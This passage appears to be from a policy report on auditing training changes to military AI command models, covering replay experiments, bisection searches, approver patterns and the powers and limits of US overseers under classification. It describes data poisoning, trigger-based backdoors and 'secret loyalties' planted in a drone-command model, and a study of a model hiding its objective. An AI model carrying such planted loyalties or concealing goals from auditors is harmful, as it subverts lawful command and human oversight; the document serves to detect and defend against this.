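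She can also check where the messages came from. The entry attributes 31,000 to exercise recordings and 9,000 to another model. If the army keeps its own archive of exercises, she can match each recording against it, and any supposed recording missing from the archive needs an explanation. The other model's messages come with their prompts, so she can see whether someone asked for orders from that office.

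Such searches work best when the harmful examples look odd. Synthetic messages that pass on another model's traits by subliminal learning would look ordinary.

In that case she can use replay as an experiment by removing a suspicious group of examples, such as all 9,000 synthetic messages, and training again from the same starting weights with the same settings. If the original model accepts unconfirmed orders and the new one refuses them, the messages she removed probably caused the behaviour. She should repeat this with another seed, and also with the same number of ordinary messages removed instead, because any change to the data affects the result a little. Each attempt takes no more computation than the original run.

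### Sign-offs that nobody read

No officer reads 40,000 messages before signing, because at five seconds each that would take more than 55 hours. An approver has to rely on a sample and a summary, and the change record contains enough detail to show whether she examined them.

The log of files opened is the most direct evidence of whether an officer examined the changes she approved. An officer who always signs within two minutes, regardless of the data set's size, or who opens only the summary, is approving changes without examining them. Her refusal rate is also evidence. If her colleagues refuse one change in 20, an officer who refused at the same rate would approve 100 in a row by chance only about six times in a thousand.

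An inspector should check how often each pair of approvers signs together, because a faction needs both signatures. Suppose ten officers share the duty and the army assigns each pair at random. There are 45 possible pairs, so each should sign about two of a contractor's 90 changes. It is very unlikely that any of the 45 pairs would sign 12 by chance. The cause could still be harmless, such as two officers working the same night shift. The inspector should compare the signatures with the duty roster and with the dates of the contractor's requests. If requests cluster on days when a strict officer is on leave, the roster alone would be hard-pressed to explain the pattern.

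These patterns can't distinguish a complicit officer from an overworked one. A careful conspirator could also avoid producing them by opening every file and leaving it on the screen for an hour. An inspector who has hundreds of changes to review and time for a few dozen can best use the patterns to decide which to examine first.

### Ten tests for a thousand changes

Sometimes the inspector sees the behaviour first and has to find the change that caused it. Suppose a drone has accepted an unconfirmed order from the staff office, and the command model has had 1,000 changes since it entered service. The original model refuses such an order and the current one accepts it.

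Because the army kept every version, she can load the one from the middle of the history. If it accepts the order, the cause lies in the first half. If it refuses, the cause lies in the second half. Either way she has ruled out 500 changes with one test. Since ten doublings give 1,024, about ten tests are enough:

| Test | Version loaded | Accepts the order? | Changes still suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
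| 1 | After change 500 | Yes | 1–500 |
| 2 | After change 250 | No | 251–500 |
| 3 | After change 375 | No | 376–500 |
| 4 | After change 437 | Yes | 376–437 |
| 5 | After change 406 | No | 407–437 |
| 6 | After change 421 | Yes | 407–421 |
| 7 | After change 413 | No | 414–421 |
| 8 | After change 417 | Yes | 414–417 |
| 9 | After change 415 | No | 416–417 |
| 10 | After change 416 | No | 417 |

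The search for a harmful change needs the final weights of every version. Each version of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, so a thousand versions take up 140 terabytes, or less if many of the changes affected only prompts or filters. If someone has deleted some of the weights, the search may end with a short list of possible changes instead of a single change.

The method also works only if the inspector can trigger the behaviour. If the model obeys the office only when a message contains an odd phrase, and the inspector doesn't know the phrase, every version will refuse and the search can't begin. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need several triggers at once. They also describe more sophisticated secret loyalties that need no trigger, in which the model pursues someone's interests by different means in different situations. They thought the models of the time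 were not yet capable of such loyalties. A single yes-or-no question would probably not reveal one if it did appear.

Each version needs several tests when a behaviour appears only some of the time. The model from run 1, the abandoned attempt at change 417, accepted 38 of 200 unconfirmed orders, or 19 per cent. If she tries 20 orders on a version that behaves like this, there is a 1.5 per cent chance that it will accept none, which would send the search in the wrong direction. With 50 orders, the chance falls to about 3 in 100,000.

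Halving also relies on the behaviour persisting once it has appeared. If change 600 removed it and change 800 brought it back, halving will find only one of the two changes that introduced it. After finding a suspect change, the inspector should therefore test a few versions on either side of it, and some at random from the rest of the history.

Behaviour with two causes, such as the spring fine-tuning and autumn prompt edit described earlier, needs a second search. Halving the full history leads to the autumn edit. The investigator then has to keep the new prompt fixed and search the earlier weights to find the spring fine-tuning.

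### What access is worth

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that is the best-known test of how much an examiner gains from having a model's weights and training data. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it.

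This supports keeping the files, although four teams and one model are a small sample. The game also can't show whether the weights or the data helped more, because the successful teams had both. An inspector with a full change record would also have earlier versions of the model for comparison and the names of those who asked for each change, which none of these teams had. But the teams knew they were taking part in an audit, whereas an inspector with a thousand entries has to decide which ones are worth auditing.

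### Both questions for change 417

The run had 1,250 steps, with a checkpoint every 250. An inspector who drew ten random steps would have to repeat about 125 steps to reach each one. That is as much work as the whole run, so she should repeat all of it. At 70 billion parameters, this takes roughly 35 minutes on 16 chips, or less than an hour if the settings for exact replay slow it by half.

She uses chips of the same type as the contractor's, controlled by an office that had no part in the training. If her hash differed from the record at step 700, she would repeat that stretch on a second set of machines. If both machines produced the same hash and it still differed from the record, a faulty chip would be an unlikely explanation. In this case all 1,250 hashes match the record, and the last matches the hash of the model in the drones, so the recorded training took place as described.

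To find out whether the change was harmful, she starts with the row about run 1, which the engineer abandoned for "unstable training". She repeats that run too. Its error falls smoothly, so the explanation was false. The resulting model also accepts some unconfirmed orders, so she sends 50 unconfirmed orders from each staff office to the models from before and after change 417. The old model refuses them all, while the new one accepts most of those from one office.

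Acceptance rises from one intermediate checkpoint to the next, which suggests that the cause is spread through the data. A search by sender finds the 1,200 messages. The model refuses the orders when she retrains it without those messages, but still accepts the orders when she removes 1,200 ordinary messages instead. This is strong evidence that the planted messages caused the behaviour, and that the engineer was wrong to state that the change would not affect which orders the model accepts.

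She can't yet say that he lied, because someone else may have prepared the messages. A careless labeller may also have marked real exercise orders as valid, but none of the 1,200 messages appears in the army's archive of exercises, and all of them are among the synthetic messages. The stored prompts should show what somebody asked the generating model to write, and she can first interview the holder of the account that submitted them.

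## Who may read the record

The inspector who traced the harm in change 417 to 1,200 planted messages had every file, every version of the model, and the chips to run them. A real inspector would have to get all this from the department she was investigating. No American statute appears to give anyone a specific right to read a change record, so overseers would have to rely on general powers that Congress wrote with paper files and accounts in mind.

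A good reader needs a legal right to the files, the skill to understand them, independence from the people she inspects, and some power to act on what she finds. None of the American candidates has all four.

### The defence inspector general

The Pentagon's inspector general has the broadest right of access inside the executive branch. The Inspector General Act, in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, gives every inspector general "timely access to all records" and other materials about the programmes the office oversees. These would include training data, weights and test results. Another law can narrow that right only if it expressly names the inspector general and limits the office's access, so an official cannot refuse by citing a general secrecy rule.

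Her power to enforce this right is weaker. She can subpoena documents from a contractor, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena, but she cannot subpoena a federal agency. If an army office unreasonably withholds a data set, the Act requires her to report this to the head of the department, who may be the person she is investigating. *Watchdog Barks for Access to FBI Records*, by the private watchdog group POGO, describes an earlier dispute in which the FBI kept contesting the access of the Justice Department's inspector general even after Congress had barred the department from spending money on denying it. Congress strengthened the access right in 2016.

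The defence inspector general can also subpoena witnesses, though again not federal employees, and she must notify the Attorney General seven days beforehand. For change 417, she could compel the contractor's engineer to testify, but she would need another way to question the two officers who approved the change.

She would probably have to buy the technical skill. The Act lets her appoint staff on the government pay scale, hire experts at capped daily rates, and sign contracts with private companies for audits and analyses. A contract suits replay best, because few people who can take a large model apart will work for a civil servant's salary. The office already does this in accounting. ExecutiveGov's *DOW IG Names Top Seven Challenges for FY 2027* reports that it has hired an outside firm to audit the whole department's accounts for 2027. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a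 secondary name since September 2025, so recent documents abbreviate it as DOW or DoW.)

The inspector general can recommend action but cannot dismiss anyone, bring a prosecution or ground a drone. The head of the department has six months to respond to audit recommendations and twelve months to complete any action he decides on. If he misses the second deadline, the inspector general lists the matter in each of her half-yearly reports until he finishes. Both he and the President are free to disagree with her. According to Summers and Bowman (2026), in *Another shake up at Pentagon as top general is ousted*, the inspector general found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sent secret details of air strikes in Yemen over the messaging app Signal. There was talk of replacing Hegseth, but President Trump stood by him.

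### How a Secretary can stop an inquiry

The right to all records has an exception that applies to the defence inspector general in particular. *Title 5* puts her under the authority, direction and control of the Secretary of Defense whenever an audit, investigation or subpoena requires information about any of these subjects:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence or counterintelligence
- criminal investigations related to national security that other parts of the department are conducting
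- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The Secretary may forbid the inspector general to begin, continue or complete an inquiry involving such information, to see the material, or to issue a subpoena. He only has to determine that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. The section provides no appeal. The training data of a command model would easily qualify, since recordings of exercises show how an army would pass its orders in a war. Anyone designing a change record should therefore assume that the Secretary can block an inquiry into any important entry.

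The Secretary cannot stop an inquiry without Congress hearing of it. If he stops one on 1 March, the inspector general must report this by 31 March to the armed services committees and the main government oversight committees of both houses. The Secretary then has 30 days to send them his reasons, so these could arrive as late as 30 April. A faction that included him might gain two months before Congress had both the report and his reasons.

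The 30 days are a maximum, so the inspector general could write to the committees the same day. With a witnessed log, she could attach the latest log head and the number of the entry she was examining. The committees would then know which evidence had to be preserved, even if they were not yet allowed to read it.

Officials can also obstruct an inspector general by delaying. If an office keeps postponing the files, nobody has to notify Congress, because the Secretary has not formally prohibited anything. She should set a date in advance after which she will report a delay as a refusal.

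The Energy Department, which builds the country's nuclear weapons, has a similar arrangement. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Department of Energy*, the Secretary may deny the department's inspector general access to protected nuclear data and intelligence. The Secretary could therefore keep the inspector general from reading such information in the training record of a model used in nuclear weapons or intelligence work.

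### What the inspector general has examined so far

The office has looked at military AI several times, but its public reports and notices do not describe any examination of a training pipeline (the chain of data, code and approvals that produces a model).

The audit closest to this subject is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (June 2020), which tested security controls at four parts of the department and two contractors. The auditors found that these did not consistently enforce strong passwords, scan for viruses, produce reports of activity on their systems, or review networks for unusual behaviour. An inspector would need those activity reports to compare with the change record and find unrecorded runs. The auditors also recommended a process to account accurately for AI projects. Without a complete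 list of models, an inspector cannot know which ones lack a record. The auditors examined whether outsiders or insiders could get at the data, but their published findings do not cover how authorised staff used it to change a model.

The DoD Office of Inspector General planned to evaluate both the policy work of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which directs the Pentagon's AI efforts, and its acquisition and development of AI products. The resulting *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) covers only strategy and policy. The evaluators had found problems there that they thought needed attention, and left acquisition and development for a possible later evaluation. They reported that the office was overdue with a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy, and that missing policy had caused confusion between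 it and the Chief Information Officer. In a press release from his office, Robert Storch, then the inspector general, called the report "an important first step" and said he expected more work on AI.

In June 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General announced its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) to find out which recommendations from five earlier reports remain open. The five are the 2024 evaluation, two reports with titles about quantum technologies, and two classified reports. The classified reports concern language technology in the defence intelligence agencies and the use of Maven, a system that applies AI to imagery and other intelligence, at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They may discuss training, but the public cannot tell. The memorandum announcing the evaluation lets the evaluators revise their objective, so they could still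 add a question about how these bodies record changes to their models.

AI is unlikely to become a higher priority for the inspector general soon. None of the seven management challenges that the office identified for fiscal year 2027 is about AI, according to ExecutiveGov. A new audit includes companies working on what its announcement calls "super intelligence", but it examines how the Pentagon awarded contracts, loans and investments. The inspector general said the office scoped the audit to fit its "limited resources", as quoted in RedState's *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits* (2026).

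### Who can dismiss the inspector general

Storch lost his post about two months after publishing the 2024 evaluation. On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general with a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". The Inspector General Act requires the President to notify Congress 30 days before removing an inspector general and to give a substantive reason for each removal. Storch and seven others sued, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* follows the case.

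Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the President had violated the Act by firing the inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them, according to *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). Her reasoning shows how little the Act protects an inspector general. She found that if she reinstated them, the President could give Congress the required notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later, so losing those 30 days was not an irreparable injury.

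Reyes put off deciding on other remedies until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about removing the heads of independent agencies. The Court held that the President may remove them at will, according to Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026). In July 2026 Reyes directed both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Eighteen months after the inspectors general were removed, her court had granted them no remedy.

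Lower-ranking staff may have better protection. Townhall also reports that a federal appeals court blocked the dismissal of 19 intelligence officers because the government had not let them appeal or request reassignment. If career staff in the inspector general's office have similar rights, an examination of the change record by several of them might continue even if their chief is removed.

The post of defence inspector general had no Senate-confirmed holder until December 2025, when Platte Moring took the oath. He had been a deputy general counsel in the Secretary's office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Platte Moring Sworn In as New DOW Inspector General*. His record so far is mixed evidence on whether he is compliant, as that background might suggest. Goldsmith (2026), in *Inspectors General Live!*, thinks firings, budget cuts and obstruction have weakened inspectors general as a group.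 But he also describes a report on the war with Iran in which Moring and two other inspectors general included facts that the administration had withheld and contradicted its public account.

One report on a war does not show that Moring would investigate a plot by the people who can remove him. But it was a regular quarterly report, so people would have noticed if it had not appeared. A law requiring a similar quarterly report on the change record would make it harder for a future inspector general to quietly ignore the record.

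The budget is another way to put pressure on an inspector general. She sends her request to the Secretary, who includes it in the department's proposal to the President. The Act requires the President's budget to show her original request beside the amount he proposes, so a cut is visible. The budget must also include her comments if she believes the difference would substantially hamper her work. Congress can restore the money, but only if it notices the cut and agrees that it should be reversed.

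### Service inspectors and the test office

The Army, the Navy and the Air Force each have an inspector general, normally a senior serving officer. Under Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, the Army's inspector general inquires into the service's discipline and efficiency when the Secretary of the Army or the Army's chief of staff orders it. These inspectors know the units and can enter a hangar without much explanation, so they would be the natural choice to remove a drone's storage drive and hash the weights.

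But they work for the leaders whose programmes they inspect. Summers and Bowman report that Hegseth has dismissed about two dozen senior officers without explanation, and that Congress is considering a rule that would require him to consult lawmakers first. An officer in that position would need unusual courage to report that a superior had arranged a secret loyalty. For this reason, Congress bars members of the armed forces from serving as the defence inspector general.

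Each military department also has auditors, but a recent case shows that their formal independence can mean little in practice. The defence inspector general investigated the Navy's auditor general for harassing subordinates, according to Military Times' *Navy's head auditor harassed, ridiculed subordinates, probe finds* (2026). Of 27 witnesses, 23 had seen, experienced or heard of such behaviour, and witnesses said that they and their colleagues had no safe or effective way to complain. The case did not involve AI, but people who are afraid to report a superior's harassment are unlikely to report more dangerous conduct.

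The defence inspector general may ask these service offices for help, and the Act directs her to coordinate with them. Service inspectors could collect hashes from the machines while her staff compared them with the log, so that nobody in the service decided what counted as a match.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, has more of the necessary skill. Title 10 gives the director access to any department records and data he considers necessary, and a major weapons programme generally cannot move to full production until he has reported on its tests. He reports to both Congress and the Secretary. His testers could run the halving search through old versions of a model, or try unconfirmed orders on a new one.

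But their main work comes before a weapon enters full production, and training changes continue for as long as a model is in service. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth also ordered the office cut by about half, from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. An army that changed its models every week would need either more testers or software that ran most of the tests.

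### The legislature's audit office

GAO works for Congress, so the Secretary of Defense cannot order it to drop an inquiry. Title 31 of the U.S. Code requires agencies to give GAO the information it needs about their activities and allows GAO to inspect their records. GAO may evaluate a programme on its own initiative, and must do so when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks.

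If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, GAO can take these steps:

1. It writes to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to describe what he is withholding and explain why.
2. If it still cannot inspect the record, it files a report with the President, the budget director, the Attorney General, the head of the agency and Congress.
3. After another 20 days, it may sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can punish disobedience as contempt.

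The procedure takes at least 40 days before the lawsuit begins. GAO cannot sue if the President has designated the activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or if another statute specifically exempts the record. The President or the budget director can also prevent a suit by certifying both that the record falls under certain exemptions in the freedom of information law, such as the one for internal deliberations, and that its disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. Neither may delegate that decision, and the certification must include a complete explanation.

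An army that invoked these limits would still have a duty to give GAO the change record, but GAO could not use this procedure to make it comply.

A lawsuit by GAO is a weak threat. In 2002 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, sued Vice President Cheney over the records of an energy policy group (*Plaintiff's Consolidated Reply in Support of His Motion for Summary Judgment*). The court dismissed the case because he had not shown that he had personally suffered the kind of injury that gives someone the right to sue. Congress expressly authorised such suits in 2017, but courts may still dismiss them because the injury requirement comes from the Constitution.

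GAO can subpoena a company's records only where a law or an agreement already gives it access. So if the training data for a command model sits on a vendor's servers, the contract should give GAO the right to inspect it.

GAO is the most independent of the American candidates. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. GAO also has a technology assessment team, and in 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI that covers data, performance and monitoring. It would be well placed to judge whether an army keeps its record properly. However, it works through separate studies that often take a year or more, so it would be unlikely to notice a harmful change in time.

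### Committees of Congress

The armed services committees have the most power of any reader, since they write the annual defence authorisation act and can summon the people who run a programme. The majority controls how they use that power, and a chair from the President's party may not want to embarrass him. The minority usually cannot issue a subpoena on its own, but it can ask others, such as an inspector general, to investigate. RedState reports that the inspector general's audit of Pentagon awards followed a request from Democratic lawmakers, who were then in the minority.

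An election can quickly change how willing the committees are to investigate. Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November 2026 and will control both houses from January, according to LB.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону проведе масштабний аудит оборонних контрактів* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Bloomberg. They have promised to investigate possible conflicts of interest in Pentagon contracts. A change record is useful to a new majority if it preserves what happened while the previous one was not investigating.

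The intelligence committees have a different claim, because federal law requires the executive to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities without waiting for a request. A model that picks out targets in satellite images might come under both the intelligence and the armed services committees, while one that relays orders to drones would probably come only under the armed services committees. The committees should agree in writing which of them reads the entries for each model, because otherwise each may assume that the other is doing it.

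Neither kind of committee has many staff who could interpret a training run, so both would depend on GAO or outside experts. Their subpoenas can also be hard to enforce. If an official defies one, the committee can ask its house to hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the Attorney General serves the same President as the official.

### Courts and contractors

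Judges are the most independent readers and can compel almost anyone to produce a file. They can appoint experts if they don't know enough about machine learning. But a court can't read the record until somebody brings a case, and the 2002 suit shows that even a senior official may not qualify to bring one. Courts are likely to see the record late, as evidence against a particular person.

A contractor has ample skill but little independence. It wrote much of the material and may still hold the only complete copy of the training data. It should be able to read its own entries and keep its receipts for them, but not see which entries an overseer has opened. The engineer who made change 417, for example, would learn a great deal about the overseer's inquiry from a notice that someone had just requested the files of run 1.

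A rival contractor could help an inspector repeat a training run, since it has the right engineers and machines, but it would also have a commercial reason to find fault. The inspector should therefore ask the contractor for results she can reproduce, such as a hash or a test score, and draw the conclusions herself.

### Inspectors who can log in

Several countries let an overseer search an agency's systems directly instead of waiting for officials to select files. The best examples come from intelligence oversight.

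Norway's parliament elects the seven members of the EOS Committee, which oversees the country's intelligence and security services, including the military one. The law gives the committee access to the services' archives, registers, premises and installations, and during inspections its own staff search the services' computer systems. The committee cannot give the services orders, but it can criticize them, and it reports to parliament.

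The Dutch CTIVD reviews the civilian and military intelligence services, and the law entitles it to direct access to the data they process. Most of its recommendations do not bind the government, but a temporary law in force since July 2024 lets it order the services to stop certain operations against countries with offensive cyber programmes. The government can appeal such an order to the country's highest administrative court.

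Australia gives the task to one official, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, whose staff regularly inspect the agencies' records. The Inspector-General can compel people to hand over documents and answer questions, and can enter an agency's premises. The government cannot remove the Inspector-General over a policy disagreement. The office's recommendations are again advisory.

These bodies mainly check whether surveillance was lawful by reading warrants, search logs and reports. They do not supervise drone units, and their experience is of little help in finding a loyalty planted in a model's weights. An army could, however, copy their use of log-ins. An American inspector general with a log-in to an office's change record would not have to ask the office for it, so the office could not delay her by answering slowly.

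When a reader views the record through a log-in, the people who run the server decide what she sees. They could show her a split view, a version of the log that differs from the one shown to others. She should therefore check each entry against a witnessed log head or, better, keep a full copy of the entries on a machine in her own office.

### Patrols and alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described this choice in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked: Police Patrols versus Fire Alarms* (1984). In police-patrol oversight, Congress checks a sample of an agency's activities for violations, on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy. Congress steps in when they complain.

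"Congressional Oversight Overlooked: Police Patrols versus Fire Alarms" argues that a Congress that seems to neglect oversight may prefer, with good reason, to respond to complaints (fire alarms) rather than inspect agencies itself (police patrols). Patrols waste time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, and a sample can easily miss the violations that hurt voters. Someone whose pension has not arrived will notice without help from Congress, and will be grateful to the member who fixes it.

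The argument depends on a victim who notices the harm and is free to complain. A harmful training change may have no such victim for years, because the drones behave normally, the data is secret, and the people the change would hurt have never heard of the model. People would notice the change only when the drones obeyed the wrong office, which would be too late.

An insider, such as an engineer who disliked what he was asked to train, could raise an alarm earlier. Another part of *Title 5* lets employees of four defence intelligence agencies bring an "urgent concern" to the defence inspector general, and the Act forbids reprisals against employees and service members who go to her. Software can also raise an alarm, when a platform rejects a model or a witness refuses to countersign, but only if procedure is broken. Change 417 had two signatures and a valid entry, so it would have set off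 no software alarm, and someone had to open the entry and question run 1.

Patrols therefore matter more here than in most government work, and they need standing access, meaning the overseer can read entries at any time without asking. Access on request suits an alarm, when she already knows what to look for, but a letter asking for change 417 also warns everyone involved. They cannot rewrite the log unnoticed, but they can agree on a story, transfer a witness, or act before she finishes.

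The case against standing access is that it creates another copy of a very sensitive file. A foreign spy in the inspector general's office could learn how every model in the army had changed. The overseer could also misuse what she reads, so another body, perhaps GAO, should hold a log of her searches.

A mixed arrangement keeps most of the benefit. The overseer has standing access to the entries, which are short, and requests the data sets and weights only when an entry makes her suspicious. Each entry contains the hash of every file involved, so if an office refuses to hand one over, she can tell Congress exactly which file it is withholding. She can hide her interest in one change by requesting the files for several others at the same time.

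An inspector general has to decide which changes to examine. Suppose an army makes 1,000 training changes a year and her staff can examine 100. If they choose at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of examining any given harmful change. If 80 of the changes affect models that accept or pass on orders, they can examine all 80 and pick the other 20 at random. The chance of examining a given harmful change elsewhere falls to about 2 per cent, but a model that labels photographs, for example, cannot be used to carry out an order to surround a parliament.

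### The readers compared

| Reader | Access | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defence inspector general | All the department's records; subpoenas for contractors | The Secretary can stop an inquiry, and the President can remove the holder |
| Service inspectors general | Their own service's records, usually on its leaders' orders | They serve under the people they inspect |
| Operational test office | Department records needed for its work | It works mainly before full production, and Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half |
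| GAO | Agency records; contractors' records where a law or contract allows | Slow, and the President can block a lawsuit |
| Armed services committees | Hearings, subpoenas and control of legislation | The majority decides whether to look; few technical staff |
| Intelligence committees | Information on intelligence activities, without asking | Models used only in combat may fall outside their remit |
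| Courts | Whatever a case makes relevant | They cannot start an inquiry and usually see the evidence late |
| Contractors | Their own files and entries | They have a stake in the result |
| EOS Committee, CTIVD and Australia's Inspector-General | Direct access to intelligence agencies' systems or records | They do not cover combat units, and most of their findings are advisory |

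## Auditing records that are classified

An overseer with a legal right to see the record of a training change can still read it only if she holds the required security clearance. For the most secret programmes, her name must also be on a short list of people allowed access. Each requirement reduces the number of people who can read the record, and very few of those who remain are likely to understand a training run.

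### Levels, need-to-know and compartments

American officials classify information at one of three levels, based on the harm they expect from a leak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a leak of Confidential information would damage national security, a leak of Secret information would do serious damage, and a leak of Top Secret information would do "exceptionally grave damage". The agency that produced the information chooses the level.

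A security clearance makes someone eligible to see information at a given classification level, but she must also have a "need to know", meaning that her work requires the particular information. Compartments, which are separately controlled groups of information, restrict access further. The best-known compartments hold sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods.

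A special access programme is a classified programme with stricter access rules than its classification level alone would require. The Department of Defense's instruction on managing these programmes, *DoDI 5205.11* (2024), distinguishes them by how much outsiders may know. The department admits that an acknowledged programme exists but keeps its details secret, while even the existence of an unacknowledged programme is secret. A waived programme is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from the usual reports to Congress. The army's command model might be classified only as Secret, but if the army's drones carried a jammer from a special access programme, the training data could bring the model's whole change record under that programme's rules.

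### What section 119 tells Congress

Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code forbids the Pentagon to start a special access programme until it has notified the defence committees and 30 days have passed. These are the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses, including the appropriations subcommittees on defence. The Secretary must also tell them about a planned change in a programme's classification, normally 14 days ahead. The section calls for annual reports with a short description, the milestones and the cost of each programme, although an editorial note lists them as ending on 31 December 2021. None of these provisions mentions training changes, so a committee could know a programme's exact budget without learning of a particular training change.

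The Secretary may leave information out of these reports, case by case, if he determines that including it would harm national security. He must then give the information and his reasons to the chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of each defence committee. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, puts their number at eight. The Pentagon's instruction also allows access for each committee's staff directors and one security manager, but anyone else needs the approval of the Secretary or his deputy. A chair who wanted a machine-learning expert on her staff to examine the change record of a programme waived in this way would therefore need that approval.

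Congress has tried to limit such restrictions. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* sets similar reporting rules for programmes under other special controls. Since December 2021, it has also barred the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defence committees' access to any classified programme within the committees' jurisdiction. A committee could cite this ban if the Pentagon cut off its access to a change record it had been reading. It is unclear how the ban applies to waived programmes, because Congress left the waiver in place.

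### How many people could read change 417

Members of Congress receive clearances automatically on election, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Before they see any classified information, House members must swear not to disclose it, while senators take no such oath. Staff need a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Each member may have two cleared personal staff, and senators on certain committees may have a third. Personal staff in the House may not have access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and no member's personal staff may have access to special access programmes. For programmes that the Secretary has not waived, the Pentagon's instruction allows access for one staff member from each party on each defence committee and one nominee of each of the four party leaders.

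The table applies these rules to the entry for change 417. The numbers are upper limits, since need-to-know restrictions would exclude many of these people, and they leave out the intelligence committees. The four defence committees have had about 175 members in total in recent years. The last column assumes that one reader in 50 could tell from the row on run 1 that "unstable training" was a poor explanation. That share is a guess and is probably too high.

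| Where the entry is held | Members | Staff | Readers who would understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 535 | About 1,070 personal staff, plus committee staff | About 32 |
| Top Secret with SCI | 535 | About 200 personal staff of senators, plus committee staff | About 15 |
| Special access programme | About 175 | 12 | About 4 |
| Waived programme | 8 | 12 | Fewer than 1 |

For a waived programme, the chance that even one of the 20 readers would understand the entry is about 33 per cent. Four of the 20 are security managers, whose job is to look after the documents. Members have little time to read log entries, so the number of staff probably matters more, and it falls from more than a thousand to twelve. GAO could supply expertise, but the Pentagon grants GAO staff access only for specific projects, and consults the committees' leaders first unless Congress has already assigned the work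 by law.

A change of majority in the House does not immediately give new staff access to classified records. The Congressional Research Service notes that House staff cannot receive interim clearances, so people the Democrats hire in January may wait months before they can read them.

### The case for keeping the record closed

A complete change record would be one of the most valuable things a foreign intelligence service could steal from an army. An enemy that had the weights could run the command model on its own computers and secretly try millions of forged orders. The test results would save it much of that work, because they list the cases the model gets wrong. The training data would show how units speak on the radio, who confirms an order and what happens when the confirmation does not arrive. Drones that run the same weights have the same flaws, so a trick that worked on one would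 probably work on several hundred.

The damage from a stolen record would also last, because an army may need months to retrain and test a model that an enemy has studied, whereas it can change a stolen password in a minute. The retrained model would probably start from the old one's weights and keep some of its behavior. Because the record covers every version, the thief could see which weaknesses the army had failed to fix.

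The timing of entries can reveal operations even if outsiders cannot read the entries themselves. An army that makes 1,000 training changes a year averages fewer than three a day. If it makes 15 in two days, an enemy that has just switched on a new jammer learns that the jammer works. A similar burst in a quiet month could suggest that the army is preparing its drones for somewhere new.

Each additional reader of a classified record is another person whom a spy could recruit, deceive or hack. If each reader has a one-in-10,000 chance of being the source of a leak in any year, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is about 2 per cent with 20 readers, 18 per cent with 200 and 80 per cent with 1,600. The Washington Times (2021) reported concern among security officials when the Pentagon stopped requiring a counter-intelligence questionnaire for access to its special access programmes.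 The change made access easier for political appointees, members of Congress and the staff of the oversight committees. Officials who guard these programmes can fairly object to wider oversight because a foreign service needs only one careless or disloyal reader.

This argument is very strong against copying weights and data sets, but weaker against letting a few more people read short entries at a guarded site.

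### When the classifier is the suspect

The office that makes a training change may also decide how its log entry is classified. A faction that controls the office could then choose who can read the evidence against it. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, but someone has to read the entry to find the violation.

A faction might avoid the 30-day wait for a new special access programme by moving the command model's record into an existing one. The Pentagon's instruction counts adding sensitive information to an existing programme's protections as a way of establishing those protections, but it is unclear whether section 119 would treat that as starting a programme. If it did not, officials could move the record without the wait and reduce its possible readers in Congress from about 1,600 to fewer than 200. The Secretary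 can also approve a "carve-out", which relieves the agency that normally inspects contractors' security of that duty for a particular programme, so one fewer outside body would visit the contractor that trained the model.

Insiders who want to warn Congress face a similar obstacle. Air Force guidance quoted in Aftergood (2011) made it "strictly forbidden" for employees or companies to brief members or their staff on these programmes without approval from the Pentagon's central office for them. Under the 2024 instruction, Pentagon employees must notify and coordinate with the programme offices before briefing Congress. An official who had doubts about run 1 would have to alert the people he suspected, or go to the inspector general, whose inquiry the Secretary could stop.

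A directive from the Department of Defense (2024) establishes a committee to oversee these programmes, but an internal committee cannot settle a suspicion about the department's own leaders. The security officials are right that few people should see the full record, as are the overseers who say that people under suspicion should not choose who sees it. An army can partly meet both demands by releasing facts about the record without releasing its contents.

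### Counts, published late

Publishing only totals would reveal the least. Six months after each quarter ends, the army could publish how many training changes it made, how many its officers refused, how many it logged late and how often units used the emergency override. If overrides rose from 40 a year to 400, the public would have reason to ask why. The report would require little more than a clerk's time, and rounding the totals to the nearest 50 would hide most short-term changes in tempo.

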